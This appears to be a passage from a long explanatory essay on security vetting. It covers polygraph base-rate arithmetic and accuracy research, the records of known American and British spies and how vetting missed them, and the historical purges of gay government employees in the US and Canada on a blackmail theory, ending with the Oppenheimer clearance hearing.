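The example may also overstate the polygraph's usefulness, because spies are probably much rarer than one in 1,000. At one spy in 50,000, the rate assumed earlier for debt, only about one in 10,000 of the people who failed this test would be a spy.

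### Suspicious and friendly thresholds

An agency can reduce the number of loyal people who fail by moving the cut-off. The National Research Council called a cut-off "suspicious" if it fails many people and "friendly" if it fails few. With the accuracy fixed at 0.90, the results for the same 10,000 employees are:

| Share of spies who fail | Spies who fail | Loyal people who fail | Spies who pass |
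|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 8 |

An agency that chose the most lenient cut-off could truthfully report that its test classified 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but calling everyone loyal without testing anyone would be correct for 99.9 percent.

The friendly cut-off also makes a pass nearly worthless as evidence of loyalty. An employee has a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test and about a one in 1,245 chance after passing it. With the suspicious cut-off, the chance after passing falls to about one in 4,200, but the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people.

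Agencies seemed to prefer lenient cut-offs. Of 8,784 people who took one kind of Defense Department test, 290, or about 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and its director said that fewer than 1 percent had unresolved results. The National Research Council concluded that most serious spies would pass tests that so few people fail.

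This would matter less if officials treated a pass as the weak evidence it is. But the Council's discussions with polygraph and counterintelligence officials suggested a widespread belief that anyone who passes is "cleared". Some agencies gave new recruits full access to classified material after they passed, before their background investigations were complete. If a friendly polygraph leads an agency to relax its other checks, a spy could be safer there than at an agency with no polygraph.

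No single cut-off is right for every post. Wrongly rejecting an airport baggage screener does less harm than wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist, who is hard to replace and may find it hard to get other work in the field. A cut-off that flags more people makes more sense for the baggage screener, and for any post in which a spy could do enormous damage. The Council complained that polygraph staff showed little awareness that they were making this choice. Some examiners also seemed to shift the cut-off unintentionally by making the interview more or less tense.

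### The same arithmetic for other checks

The formula applies to any check that sorts people into suspect and safe. Its inputs for most vetting methods are unknown, so the following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose that four million people hold clearances and 80 of them, or one in 50,000, are spies. Suppose also that over a year, continuous vetting issues automated alerts about 60 percent of the spies and 5 percent of everyone else. Security staff would then have 48 alerts about spies and about 200,000 about other people, so roughly one alert in 4,200 would concern a spy.

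Suppose the agency uses the same alerts to look for people who will mishandle classified documents, and that one clearance holder in 50 will do so. If the alerts flag 60 percent of these people and 5 percent of the rest, about one alert in five is correct. The system would be useful for finding careless people, even though it is almost useless for finding spies, who are much rarer.

A weak test can still help investigators decide where to look. In the Council's example, one in 1,000 employees was a spy, compared with one in 200 of those who failed the polygraph. If investigators can look closely at only some of the staff, they will find more spies among those who failed than among the same number of people chosen at random.

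A second check can narrow the group further. If it had the same error rates as the polygraph and made its mistakes independently, about 6 spies and 256 loyal people would fail both, or one spy in about 41 people. But about 4 of the 10 spies would have passed at least one check. A second polygraph may add little, because the checks have to make different mistakes, and someone who reacts strongly out of nervousness the first time will probably be nervous again. The Council suggested combining screening methods in sequence, as doctors do with medical tests, but found no serious research on this approach.

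### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council chose the 0.90 in its example as a favourable assumption. It called the actual evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". It concluded that polygraphs can separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when investigators ask about a specific event and the people tested have no training in beating the test. It gave no figure for screening, but thought accuracy there was almost certainly lower.

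Nearly all the good studies were about specific events, and many used mock crimes, in which volunteers have little to lose. Studies of real cases have a different weakness, because researchers often learn the truth only from confessions. Suppose examiners give a test no better than a coin toss to 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, and 50 of each group fail. The examiners question only those who failed, and 20 of the guilty confess. A researcher who counts only the cases confirmed by confession will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed, so the test will seem to have caught every guilty person.

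The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cited 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy rates of 80 to 98 percent, according to Cumming. It conceded that most concerned specific events, but argued that screening records the same reactions and relies on the same psychology, so its accuracy should not be much lower. This doesn't address the Council's point that general questions are more ambiguous. Accuracy rates can also look too high if researchers leave out inconclusive charts, which made up from none to half of the results in a group of Defense Department screening studies.

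Even at the top of the association's range, with 98 percent of spies failing and 98 percent of loyal employees passing, testing the Council's 10,000 employees would still flag about 200 loyal people along with the 10 spies.

Research since 2003 has not settled the argument. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer studies and found that their quality had changed little and that the Council's conclusions "still stand". They also accused polygraph supporters of misrepresenting the Council's report as evidence that the test is at least 90 percent accurate. They repeated the argument about confessions, which Iacono had made in a 1991 thought experiment. The American Polygraph Association's journal published a reply, *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), that disputed how he had constructed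 the experiment.

The strongest case for the polygraph since then comes from Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. They combined 138 data sets and found an average effect size of 0.69, counting inconclusive results. This number measures how closely the results track the truth, not the percentage that were right. They concluded that the test can be accurate, and that it is more informative than unaided human judgment of honesty at almost any base rate. They also found better results when the people tested were more motivated. This bears on examiners' claim that laboratory studies underrate the polygraph by using volunteers with little at stake, for which the Council had seen no good evidence.

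One of the three authors worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the work. Honts and his colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the field studies and problems in the profession that lower accuracy in practice. But both reviews cover the kind of test that examiners use in criminal investigations. Even if Honts and his colleagues are right, their result does not show how well the polygraph works on employees whom nobody suspects, and it does not change the base rate.

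### Admissions and deterrence

The agencies' best reply to the Council was that polygraph screening can be useful even if the charts are unreliable. Kyle McSlarrow, then deputy secretary of energy, made this case at a September 2003 Senate hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). He said that screening by various agencies had led employees to admit giving secrets to foreign intelligence officers, hiding contacts with them, and seriously considering espionage. He said it had also exposed applicants whom foreign governments had sent to get jobs.

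McSlarrow gave no numbers, but FBI figures suggest how much polygraph results depend on what people say. The National Research Council reported that the FBI gave about 27,000 tests to applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 people deceptive. Almost 4,000 of them had admitted a disqualifying act or a fact missing from their application. Fewer than 1,800 were judged deceptive on the chart alone.

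Admissions are valuable to an agency, but they are poor evidence that the machine works. In a 1978 experiment, researchers gave students advance information about a test and later asked whether they had received any. Of 20 students connected to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with 1 of 20 who were simply asked. The students confessed because they believed the machine worked. The Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more admissions than a fake one.

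Belief in the polygraph can also produce false admissions. In another experiment, researchers gave people a fake chart showing a strong reaction to a question about a small theft they had not committed, and 17 percent then admitted to it. An agency that counts every admission as a success needs to confirm each one with evidence other than the chart that prompted it.

The claim that polygraphs deter spies is harder to test. Someone planning to spy may avoid a job that requires a polygraph, and McSlarrow proposed random tests partly because they are harder to prepare for. But when Senator Jeff Bingaman asked whether any reliable evidence showed a deterrent effect, McSlarrow answered, "I do not think we know that." Bingaman suspected that the polygraph deterred as many loyal scientists as spies, but admitted that he had no evidence either.

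Deterrence also depends on people believing that the test works and that failing it has consequences. A friendly cut-off therefore deters less once employees realise that almost nobody fails. Trained spies, who should worry agencies most, have the least reason to fear the test.

McSlarrow compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators check but do not treat as proof, and proposed that the department never refuse access on the test result alone. This is a reasonable way to use a weak test, provided the checking ends. If investigators find nothing, the employee may be innocent or a careful spy, and an agency that can't tolerate any doubt will leave the case open. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. McSlarrow wanted a review board that had to reach a decision.

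He also proposed cutting the number of people subject to mandatory screening from a possible 20,000 or more to about 4,500, with random tests for a further group. Bingaman estimated that testing about 5,000 people would still wrongly flag about 800. McSlarrow replied that people failed the department's tests at a much lower rate than in the Council's example. A lower rate meant that fewer loyal employees would be wrongly flagged, but by the Council's arithmetic it also meant that most spies would pass.

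The department went further in October 2006, when it stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause, such as foreign ties that needed explaining. It kept some tests for employees chosen for random counterintelligence reviews. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had ended general polygraph screening in 1953 because false positives harmed morale and recruitment.

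## Spies who held clearances

Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency both passed polygraph tests while they were spying. Both had also passed background investigations. They were false negatives, and researchers can count at least some errors of this kind.

PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre, has kept the department's count of American spies since 1986. The department set up the centre after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been betraying secrets for 20 years. The fullest version of the count, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), describes 209 people who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. They include some who fled or died before trial, and some who leaked to the press or broke export laws.

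### What the count contains

At least 138 of the 209, about two-thirds, held a clearance when they started spying. Most of the others worked with someone who had access, passed on unclassified information, or relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. The table groups people by when they started spying and lists one motive for each, either the only one or the strongest.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
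|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Motive: grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Motive: coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |

Money was the most common motive in every period, but since 1990 divided loyalties, meaning a stronger commitment to another country or cause, have been nearly as common. This makes financial checks less useful for detecting spies. Of the 50 people since 1990 whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, though in some cases only because the FBI stopped them before they were paid.

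The most surprising figure is for coercion, which was the main motive for only five of the 209 spies, all of whom began before 1980. Agencies worry that foreign governments will threaten relatives such as the Ohio engineer's brother. Herbig's team inferred motives from press accounts and court records, and often from what spies said after their arrest. A spy who wanted sympathy would have good reason to claim coercion, so relying on these statements probably didn't make the number too low. Vetting may have kept out the people who were easiest to threaten. Foreign services may also rarely use threats, because a frightened agent is unreliable and may confess.

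Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening, but part of it is an artefact of her data ending in 2015. Nobody who began after 2010 could have lasted five years by then, and people who began in the 1990s and were still undetected don't appear at all. Marta Velazquez, the friend who recruited Montes for Cuba, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public didn't hear of her until 2013.

The list is also biased more generally towards careless spies. Many of those who began in the 1980s were young servicemen hoping for quick money. The usual way to volunteer was to telephone or walk into a foreign embassy, although newspapers had widely reported that the FBI watched the embassies that spies were likely to approach. A spy who avoided such mistakes was more likely to stay off the list.

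The figures also don't show how spies differ from their colleagues. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209 and of marital problems for 20, but she had no matching figures for loyal clearance holders. Few studies make this comparison, but Terry Thompson's study of 40 spies and 40 colleagues is one that does.

### Four spies and their vetting

**Aldrich Ames** joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to Moscow in April 1985. The Soviets executed ten of the agents he exposed. His managers could have noticed many warning signs. *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) recounts that he was frequently drunk at work and failed to file required reports. In 1989 he paid 540,000 dollars in cash for a house while earning less than 70,000 dollars a year, and a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means.

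The usual explanation for Aldrich Ames's wealth was that his Colombian wife came from a rich family. But in December 1990 the CIA's counterintelligence staff asked the agency's Office of Security to investigate him, citing his house, a Jaguar and several large bank deposits. He passed a polygraph the following April and kept his clearance.

The CIA had known since the mid-1980s that someone or something was exposing its Soviet agents. In 1992 one of the officers looking for the cause found that the dates of Ames's deposits matched those of his authorised meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. That November the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accused the CIA of "gross negligence" in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994).

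**Robert Hanssen** started spying for Moscow in November 1979, three years after he joined the FBI, and continued on and off until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. These dates come from *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI never gave him a polygraph during that time. He took few precautions against the FBI and used one of its telephones and answering machines for calls from his Russian handlers, according to CBS News.

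People did notice things. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, has said that he warned a supervisor in 1990 that Hanssen was keeping thousands of dollars in cash at home and might be a spy. Nobody followed it up. A few years later Hanssen broke into a senior colleague's computer and explained that he was demonstrating a weakness in the system, which his superiors believed. (The system was indeed weak.)

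In 2000 the FBI bought Moscow's file on its unnamed agent from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file included a recording of the agent's voice, which FBI staff recognised as Hanssen's. Until then, investigators had spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. The inspector general said Hanssen went undetected for so long more because of the FBI's poor security than because of any great skill, and blamed "decades of neglect", according to the Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*.

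**Ana Montes** had agreed to work for Cuba before the DIA hired her. In March 1985 she and Velazquez travelled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraphs. She became the DIA's leading analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Vetters saw a hard-working official with no debts. They saw no unusual spending either, because she spied out of conviction and took almost no money. She had a brother and a sister who worked for the FBI. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so a search of her bag would have found nothing.

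In 1996 a colleague told DIA security that he suspected Ana Montes. An investigator interviewed her, found her answers plausible and closed the case. The episode falls within the scope of the Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). In 2000 the same investigator learned that the FBI was searching for a Cuban agent in Washington, whom it knew only from scraps of intelligence, mostly intercepted messages. He compared those details with staff travel records and recognised Montes's name when it came up. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, earlier than planned, because it feared she would tell Havana about the American response to the 11 September attacks.

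**Geoffrey Prime** worked as a Russian-language linguist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, from 1968 to 1977. The Royal Air Force had first cleared him in 1966 under "positive vetting", Britain's most thorough background check at the time. According to the Prime Minister's summary in *Geoffrey Arthur Prime* (Hansard, the official record of Parliament), he offered his services to the Soviets as he was leaving the air force, just before he joined GCHQ, and passed them what he knew until November 1981.

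Vetters examined Prime three times, as an opposition peer complained (Hansard, 1982), and none of the reviews stopped him. In 1982 the police arrested him for sexual attacks on girls. Declassified UK, an investigative news site, reports that he confessed to spying only after his wife found his equipment under the floorboards. He had left GCHQ nearly five years earlier, so no further review would have caught him. The site also reports that the Security Commission, which investigated such cases, called the officials who had vetted him "incompetent and inept".

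The government accepted the commission's recommendations for stricter vetting, as Hansard (1985) records. In the same exchange, an MP asked why GCHQ staff were asked about their attitudes to the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, as part of the procedure.

### Two recent cases

Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on Discord, a chat service, apparently to impress his friends there. He was not working for a foreign government. He had received a Top Secret clearance even though, according to prosecutors, his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about guns and violence, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of those remarks.

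The Air Force Inspector General's report (2023) found that some members of Teixeira's unit knew of up to four times he had viewed or discussed intelligence he did not need for his job. Nobody told security officials the full story. The inspector general thought the leaks would probably have ended several months sooner if any of them had come forward. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people (Air Force Times, *15 Air National Guardsmen disciplined in Discord server leak*, 2023), and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

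In May 2025 prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the DIA division that looks for insider threats, with trying to give secrets to a friendly foreign government. He held a Top Secret clearance. According to the charges, he wrote that he did not share the values of the Trump administration, and he copied classified material by hand onto a notepad at his desk. The FBI learned of his offer from a tip, and an agent posing as a foreign official arranged the handover. Continuous vetting checks credit, arrests and travel, which would not have revealed that he was copying classified material.

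### Why vetting missed them

Some spies turned after their agencies had cleared them. Ames had worked for the CIA for 23 years before he sold any secrets, and nobody has shown that the agency was wrong to clear him originally. This seems to be common. Of the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, 34 were at least 40 when they started. She also found reports that many had recently gone through a crisis, such as a divorce, an affair or an urgent need for money.

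Reinvestigations and continuous vetting are supposed to pick up such changes, but they depend heavily on reports from other people. In a 1994 poll that Herbig describes, Americans were evenly split between reporting a colleague's security violation at once and first advising the colleague to stop. Reports were extremely rare, although the rules required clearance holders to make them. In later PERSEREC focus groups, participants said they would report conduct with an obvious link to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were reluctant to report drinking or a bad marriage. It is hard to excuse Teixeira's colleagues on those grounds, because what they saw directly involved secrets.

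Self-reporting has the same weakness to a greater degree. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student in 2011 and passed defence secrets to her. He listed her among his foreign contacts, as his clearance required, but changed her name to a man's.

In other cases somebody did report the sign, but the people who received the report found an innocent explanation, as they did with Ames's house and with Montes in 1996. Most officials who say that rich in-laws paid for an expensive house are telling the truth. Because spies are so rare, a security officer who believes every innocent explanation will nearly always be right. The remedy is to check the explanations that are easy to check. The CIA could have asked Ames to show that money had come from Colombia, and it could have compared his deposits with his meetings in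 1990 instead of waiting until 1992.

The hardest spies to find gave almost no outward sign, and Montes gave few. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, also spied for Cuba without pay, working with his wife for 30 years. Vetting might have done better in his case, because by Herbig's account the couple had grown marijuana in their basement and travelled illegally to Cuba before he got his clearance. But neither fact would have distinguished a Cuban agent from an ageing radical who liked adventure.

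Better adjudication could have changed few of these outcomes, since an adjudicator can judge only what is in the file. It is most likely to have helped in Ames's 1991 review. The security office had a list of his unexplained purchases, and under a rule that any doubt counts against the employee, it could have suspended his access until he explained them. By then he had been spying for six years, and most of the agents he betrayed were already dead or in prison. A stricter adjudicator might also have refused Teixeira a clearance for what he said at school, but the same strictness would exclude many teenagers who say alarming things and never leak a document.

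Catching Montes and Prime sooner would have taken better investigation, or luck. For Hanssen, it would have taken a supervisor who acted on a warning and an employer that checked on its own agents.

### How spies are caught

Herbig also recorded how the authorities detected the people on her list. Published sources mention 258 methods, sometimes several for one person:

| Method | Mentions |
|---|---|
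| Surveillance | 83 |
| A tip | 71 |
| Confession | 24 |
| Telephone tap | 19 |
| Offering secrets for sale | 18 |
| Other | 43 |

The table has no separate category for background reinvestigations. Suspicious polygraph results and analysis of a suspect's finances come under "other", along with documents captured in Iraq and police searches for unrelated crimes. Vetting is therefore rarely listed as the means of detection, but the table may understate its role, because a failed polygraph can be the reason agents start following someone.

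Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained recruits, sold their names to Russia. He began spying in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The CIA and FBI then examined his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. He had spied for less than two and a half years, compared with nearly nine for Ames. The polygraph seems to have worked in his case, whatever its overall accuracy.

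The figures probably also understate the role of foreign sources and intercepted messages, because agencies hide those methods. Herbig warns that published accounts can be vague or even doctored, so a reported tip may have come from a neighbour or from a defector. Prime was arrested for reasons unrelated to security, and the CIA found Ames by investigating why it was losing its Soviet agents. Hanssen's and Montes's own agencies identified them, but only with the help of outside leads, from a file bought from a former Russian officer in his case and from intercepted messages in hers. In the 1940s, too, former couriers and decrypted cables exposed the Soviet agents whom the loyalty boards had not found.

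### The spies who never got in

Defenders of vetting object that these cases show only its failures. People whom an agency refuses, or who never apply because of the questionnaire and the polygraph, do not go on to steal secrets, so they never appear in Herbig's study.

The false-negative rate of vetting is impossible to calculate. It is the number of spies an agency cleared divided by all the spies who tried to get in, and neither number is fully known. If vetting kept out 1,400 would-be spies while the 138 on Herbig's list got through, it missed about one in eleven. If it kept out 14, it missed about ten in eleven. Both calculations leave out spies who got in and were never discovered, and they count all 138 as spies when they were hired, though many had no thought of spying then.

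The same gap in the evidence prevents defenders of vetting from claiming success. Few known spies among millions of clearance holders could mean that vetting works or that very few people want to spy, and no country has tested this by sharing secrets with people it hasn't vetted. The share of offenders without a clearance rose from 18 percent in the earliest group to 43 percent in the latest. Herbig attributes the rise partly to there being more ways to commit espionage and to prosecutors bringing more cases under laws on exports and foreign agents, so it may not mean that vetting has become harder to get past.

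At least one would-be spy failed to get in. Between 2005 and 2007, Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in China, 70,000 dollars to find a government job with access to secrets. The State Department never had to vet him, because he failed its entrance examination twice. He then applied to the CIA and lied about his Chinese contacts. Herbig thinks the agency probably saw through him well before his final interviews and polygraph in 2010. The FBI arrested him that June as he boarded a plane to South Korea, and he never saw a classified document.

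## Loyal people judged to be risks

Herbig could count 209 spies because each eventually came to light. Nobody can draw up a matching list of the loyal people whom agencies wrongly refused. Gay men and lesbians, a large group, are close to an exception. For about forty years American agencies treated them as security risks, on the theory that foreign spies could blackmail them. The agencies then dropped the rule, and researchers compared the theory with what known spies had done.

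### The blackmail theory

The purge of gay government employees grew out of the hunt for communists. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy gave the Senate examples of "unsafe risks" in the State Department, and two of the cases concerned homosexuality. About a week later a State Department official revealed that the department had already forced out 91 gay employees. An outcry followed (Adkins 2016, *These People Are Frightened to Death*), and in June the Senate ordered an investigation, led by Senator Clyde Hoey.

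Hoey's subcommittee published its findings that December in the U.S. Senate's *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950). It gave two reasons for keeping gay people out of every government job, including those that involved no secrets. It said they were "generally unsuitable", because they broke the law and offended accepted morals, and that they were security risks. The subcommittee based the first reason on what they had done and the second on a prediction of what they would do under pressure.

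The prediction was that a foreign agent could threaten to expose a gay employee and demand secrets, and that the employee would give in. The reasoning was that gay people hid their private lives because exposure would ruin them, and that criminals, some of them posing as police officers, already used the same threat to extort money from them.

Police testimony supported the first two steps. For the others the subcommittee had the opinions of the intelligence agencies, one named case, and a sentence about Nazi and Communist agents who had "attempted" to blackmail American employees. The subcommittee gave no names there and did not say whether any attempt had worked. Suspected employees usually protested that they would never give in to blackmail, and the subcommittee replied that nearly all of them feared being found out. But someone can fear exposure and still refuse to commit treason to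 prevent it.

The named case was "Captain Raedl", or Alfred Redl, a senior officer in Austro-Hungarian military intelligence who sold secrets to Russia before the First World War. The subcommittee said that Russian agents discovered he was gay, caught him in a trap and threatened to expose him. The story was popular. It appeared in TIME's *National Affairs* under the heading "Object Lesson", and a CIA document added details about a newspaper boy paid by the Russians and a holiday in the Tyrol.

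Russia probably did not use Redl's homosexuality to force him to spy. *Alfred Redl* (Beer, 2022) reviews the archival research of the previous three decades and concludes that he most likely volunteered because he needed money. The Russian officer who had supposedly entrapped him made no such claim in his own book. Another Russian officer, who dealt with Redl, described him in 1907 as "a lover of women", so that officer seems not to have known that Redl was homosexual. Nor was it a great secret in Austrian military circles. Redl also offered to spy for Italian intelligence for cash, and 1914-1918-online's *Redl, Alfred* (2014) likewise attributes his spying to a way of life that his salary could not support.

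Blackmail may have played a smaller part. Beer notes that Redl's lovers made demands on him and that blackmail by one of them added to the pressure. Even so, the Hoey subcommittee relied on a single foreign case almost forty years old and got basic facts about it wrong, dating Redl's exposure to just after war broke out in 1914, more than a year after his death.

Adkins found in the subcommittee's unpublished papers that it had heard better evidence than it used. No gay men or lesbians testified, but George Raines, a professor of psychiatry, said he had known a thousand who were well adjusted, and that psychiatrists got a distorted picture because only sick people came to see them. The acting head of a federal mediation service wrote that agencies should judge each case on its merits. Francis Flanagan, the lawyer who drafted the findings, largely ignored the doctors and called views like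 the acting head's unrealistic.

### Counting the dismissals

Between January 1947 and October 1950, civilian agencies handled 574 of these cases. They dismissed 207 people, and another 213 resigned. In 85 cases, about one in six of those settled, the agency could not substantiate the charge about the employee's private life and kept the employee. Those charges failed before anyone asked whether that private life endangered secrets. The other 69 cases were still open. The armed forces removed another 4,380 people and could not tell the subcommittee how many they had accused and then cleared.

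The number of cases involving gay employees depended on how hard officials looked. Civilian agencies handled about 5 cases a month before April 1950 and about 55 a month over the next seven months. The number rose because the Washington police had started sharing their arrest records and Congress was watching the agencies.

Eisenhower's 1953 order listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for removal, and the purge continued through the 1960s. Adkins reports that historians' estimates of the number who lost their jobs run from 5,000 to tens of thousands. The range is probably wide because many people resigned, sometimes without any record of the reason. Many of the jobs did not involve secrets. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), a study for the Defense Department, cites the removal of more than 600 people for "perversion" within 16 months, including staff of the Post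 Office and the Department of Agriculture.

Few of these people can have been spies, even on assumptions that favor the dismissals. If one government employee in 50,000 was a spy and gay employees were ten times as likely to be one, dismissing 5,000 gay employees would have removed one spy. The other 4,999 dismissals would have done nothing to prevent espionage.

Some could not find other work or had to leave their professions. Adkins found brief mentions of individuals in the committee's files, including a man who supported his sick parents and now had no income, and another who had jumped from a bridge. She writes that suicide was not uncommon.

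### Frank Kameny and the end of the bans

In 1957 the Army Map Service fired the astronomer Frank Kameny over an arrest in California the year before for consensual contact with another man. Most people in his position left quietly, but he appealed as far as the Supreme Court, where he lost in 1961. He then co-founded the Mattachine Society of Washington, which campaigned against the government's policy, and helped other people fight their cases.

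Courts gradually became more sympathetic. In 1969 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency could not dismiss someone for immoral conduct without showing that the conduct affected the job. In 1975 the Civil Service Commission stopped agencies from rejecting or firing civilian employees because of their sexuality, though the armed forces kept their own ban until 2011. The government apologised to Kameny in 2009, more than 50 years after firing him.

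Reform of security clearances took another twenty years. An agency could now employ a gay man and still refuse to trust him with secrets, and he had no good way to answer its concern. Hiding his sexuality left him vulnerable to blackmail, while being open about it meant admitting to conduct that officials regarded as criminal and perverted. In one contractor's case, a Defense Department examiner found that even an openly gay man was liable to coercion, reasoning that he denied one particular relationship and that homosexuals as a class were vulnerable to blackmail.

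The agencies eased their restrictions on gay staff at different times. According to *Gays in the Foreign Service* (1992), an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, the National Security Agency began to allow some gay staff access to its most sensitive material in 1988, and the CIA stopped treating homosexuality as disqualifying in itself at about the same time. In Britain, the ban in the diplomatic service ended in July 1991, according to *The ‘spotting a homosexual checklist’*. President Clinton's 1995 order on clearances barred American agencies from inferring anything about eligibility from sexual orientation alone.

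Just before that order, GAO's *Security Clearances* (1995) reviewed 129 of the 2,526 cases in which eight agencies had denied, revoked or suspended a clearance in fiscal year 1993, and found none decided on the basis of sexual orientation. But the Defense Department's manual still allowed the department to refuse clearances to applicants who had not told their families and co-workers that they were gay. This rule at least addressed blackmail, since a blackmailer can't use a secret that everyone already knows, but it also meant that someone might have to come out to their parents to keep a job.

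### What the spy cases showed

By 1991 PERSEREC had collected 117 cases of Americans who had spied or tried to since 1945. Sarbin reported that PERSEREC had identified six of the 117 as gay. Five had volunteered to spy, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the sixth as an accomplice. Their motives were mainly money and then resentment, much like those of the others on the list. None had been a target of blackmail, although one claimed he had been coerced.

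About one in twenty of the spies were gay, but we can conclude little from that share because nobody knew how many clearance holders were gay, and the ban had kept that number down. How they became spies is more informative, because the theory was about recruitment, and nobody on the list had become a spy in the way Hoey's subcommittee described.

The ban is unlikely to explain why there were no blackmail cases. It removed people who had been found out, and someone whose secret is already out is hard to blackmail. Gay employees who were still hiding kept their jobs, and the ban gave them more to lose if anyone exposed them. If the blackmail theory were right, they would have been the most dangerous group, and PERSEREC's list should have included some of them.

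The theory that gay staff could be blackmailed had some basis. Sarbin notes that a Soviet handler asked Clayton Lonetree, an American embassy guard who spied for Moscow, about staff who might be vulnerable, including gay staff. The KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with other men in the 1950s and used the pictures to make him spy until his arrest in 1962. Others in the same position refused. The American columnist Joseph Alsop reported a similar trap in 1957, and Sarbin describes a lesbian who told the authorities about an attempt to coerce her, although it meant revealing her secret.

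Sarbin argued that any damaging secret makes a person vulnerable, and he told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that this was "not just homosexuality". A married man hiding an affair is in the same position. An agency worried about blackmail should have asked who was hiding something and how much exposure would harm them. For gay employees, much of that harm was losing their jobs, which was the agency's own decision. A promise not to fire them would have weakened the blackmailer's threat.

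### Canada's purge

Canada adopted the same theory and took longer to abandon it. From the 1950s its federal police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, investigated civil servants, diplomats and members of the armed forces suspected of being gay, and pressed them to name others. Thousands of people lost their careers, and the purge lasted into the early 1990s.

One of the suspects was John Watkins, a former ambassador to Moscow. Soviet intelligence had learned of his affairs with men and tried to use the affairs against him. The RCMP questioned him for days in a Montreal hotel room in 1964, and he died there of a heart attack. His interrogators had found no evidence that he betrayed anything.

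In the early 1960s the government also paid Frank Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University, to develop a test that would identify gay people without relying on informants. Officials later nicknamed it the "fruit machine". It measured people's pupils as they looked at pictures of men and women, on the assumption that pupils widen at the sight of something arousing. But pupils also respond to light, and some pictures were brighter than others. Wake never got the test to work, and the project ended in 1967.

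A working machine would not have helped much. The government would have inferred a person's sexuality from the size of their pupils, a fear of exposure from their sexuality, and a readiness to betray secrets from that fear. The last inference was the weakest, and Watkins's case counted against it.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau apologised in Parliament in November 2017. The following year a court approved a settlement of up to 145 million Canadian dollars with former public servants and members of the armed forces.

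### J. Robert Oppenheimer

The purge of gay employees rested on a general rule about a class of people, but officials examined J. Robert Oppenheimer individually and exhaustively. He had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission.

In the late 1930s many of the people closest to J. Robert Oppenheimer were or had been communists, including his brother and the woman he later married. In early 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before telling Army security officers about the approach. He then gave them a false account and at first withheld Chevalier's name.

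The Atomic Energy Commission knew this in 1947, when it reviewed Oppenheimer's FBI file and let him keep his clearance. Lewis Strauss, then a commissioner, agreed. By 1953 Strauss was chairman and had fallen out with Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

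A three-member board heard evidence on J. Robert Oppenheimer for about four weeks in the spring of 1954. It found that he was a loyal citizen and unusually good at keeping secrets, but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his associations, his disregard for security rules, his conduct over the hydrogen bomb and a lack of candour in his testimony. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. He pointed out that the Atomic Energy Commission had held most of this information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and argued that Oppenheimer was if anything less of a risk seven years later.

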